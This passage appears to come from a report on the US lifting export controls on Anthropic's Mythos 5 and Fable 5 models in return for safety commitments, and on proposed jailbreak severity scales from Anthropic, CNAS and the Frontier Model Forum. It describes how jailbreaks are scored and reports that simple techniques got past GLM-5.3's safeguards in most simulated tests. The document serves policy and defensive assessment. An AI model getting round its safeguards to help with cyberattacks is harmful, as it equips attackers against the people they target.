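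The government relaxed its export controls on 26 June, when it allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including for future models. His letter is quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report. Lutnick also announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, in the words of Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

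Anthropic's own commitments were more specific, and included giving government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company also promised to assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for government research and notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes the commitments as made in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a government can be persuaded solely by the claim that what slips past safeguards is too incomplete to be useful. The comparison tests may have convinced officials, with the commitments helping them avoid embarrassment, or officials may never have accepted the tests and settled for a new classifier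 and more influence over future releases. What Lutnick and Anthropic have published fits either explanation.

The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

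Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale for cyberattack jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable's return. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

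Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
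| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Assessors add the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes it materially worse, so the draft makes some allowance for aggregation.

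If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and it gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The rule makes sense, because otherwise a famous trick that gives attackers nothing new could get a high rating. It also makes the rating depend on the baseline of what attackers can already do. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak is therefore serious in December 2021 but scores zero today, although the model does exactly the same thing in both cases.

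By the same reasoning, the leak in the Amazon report would score zero if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. The scale can't show whether they are right, because an assessor still has to choose between scoring what a researcher demonstrated and scoring the most an attacker could obtain.

The baseline for more serious attacks has also risen since June. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so people can download it and run it themselves. A Fable jailbreak that gave attackers the same ability would have been a large gain for them in June. By October, an assessor could have given it a much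 lower score because GLM-5.3 already offered that ability, even though attackers would be better equipped than before.

CNAS proposed its own four criteria in June. Like Anthropic's, they cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting answers are and how easily other people can get the jailbreak. The fourth is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or extended work by an AI agent, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately. This could matter a great deal for a project that needs weeks of help.

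By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating system, similar to CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The system was still a proposal, and the Commerce Department did not have to consult such a score before restricting another model.
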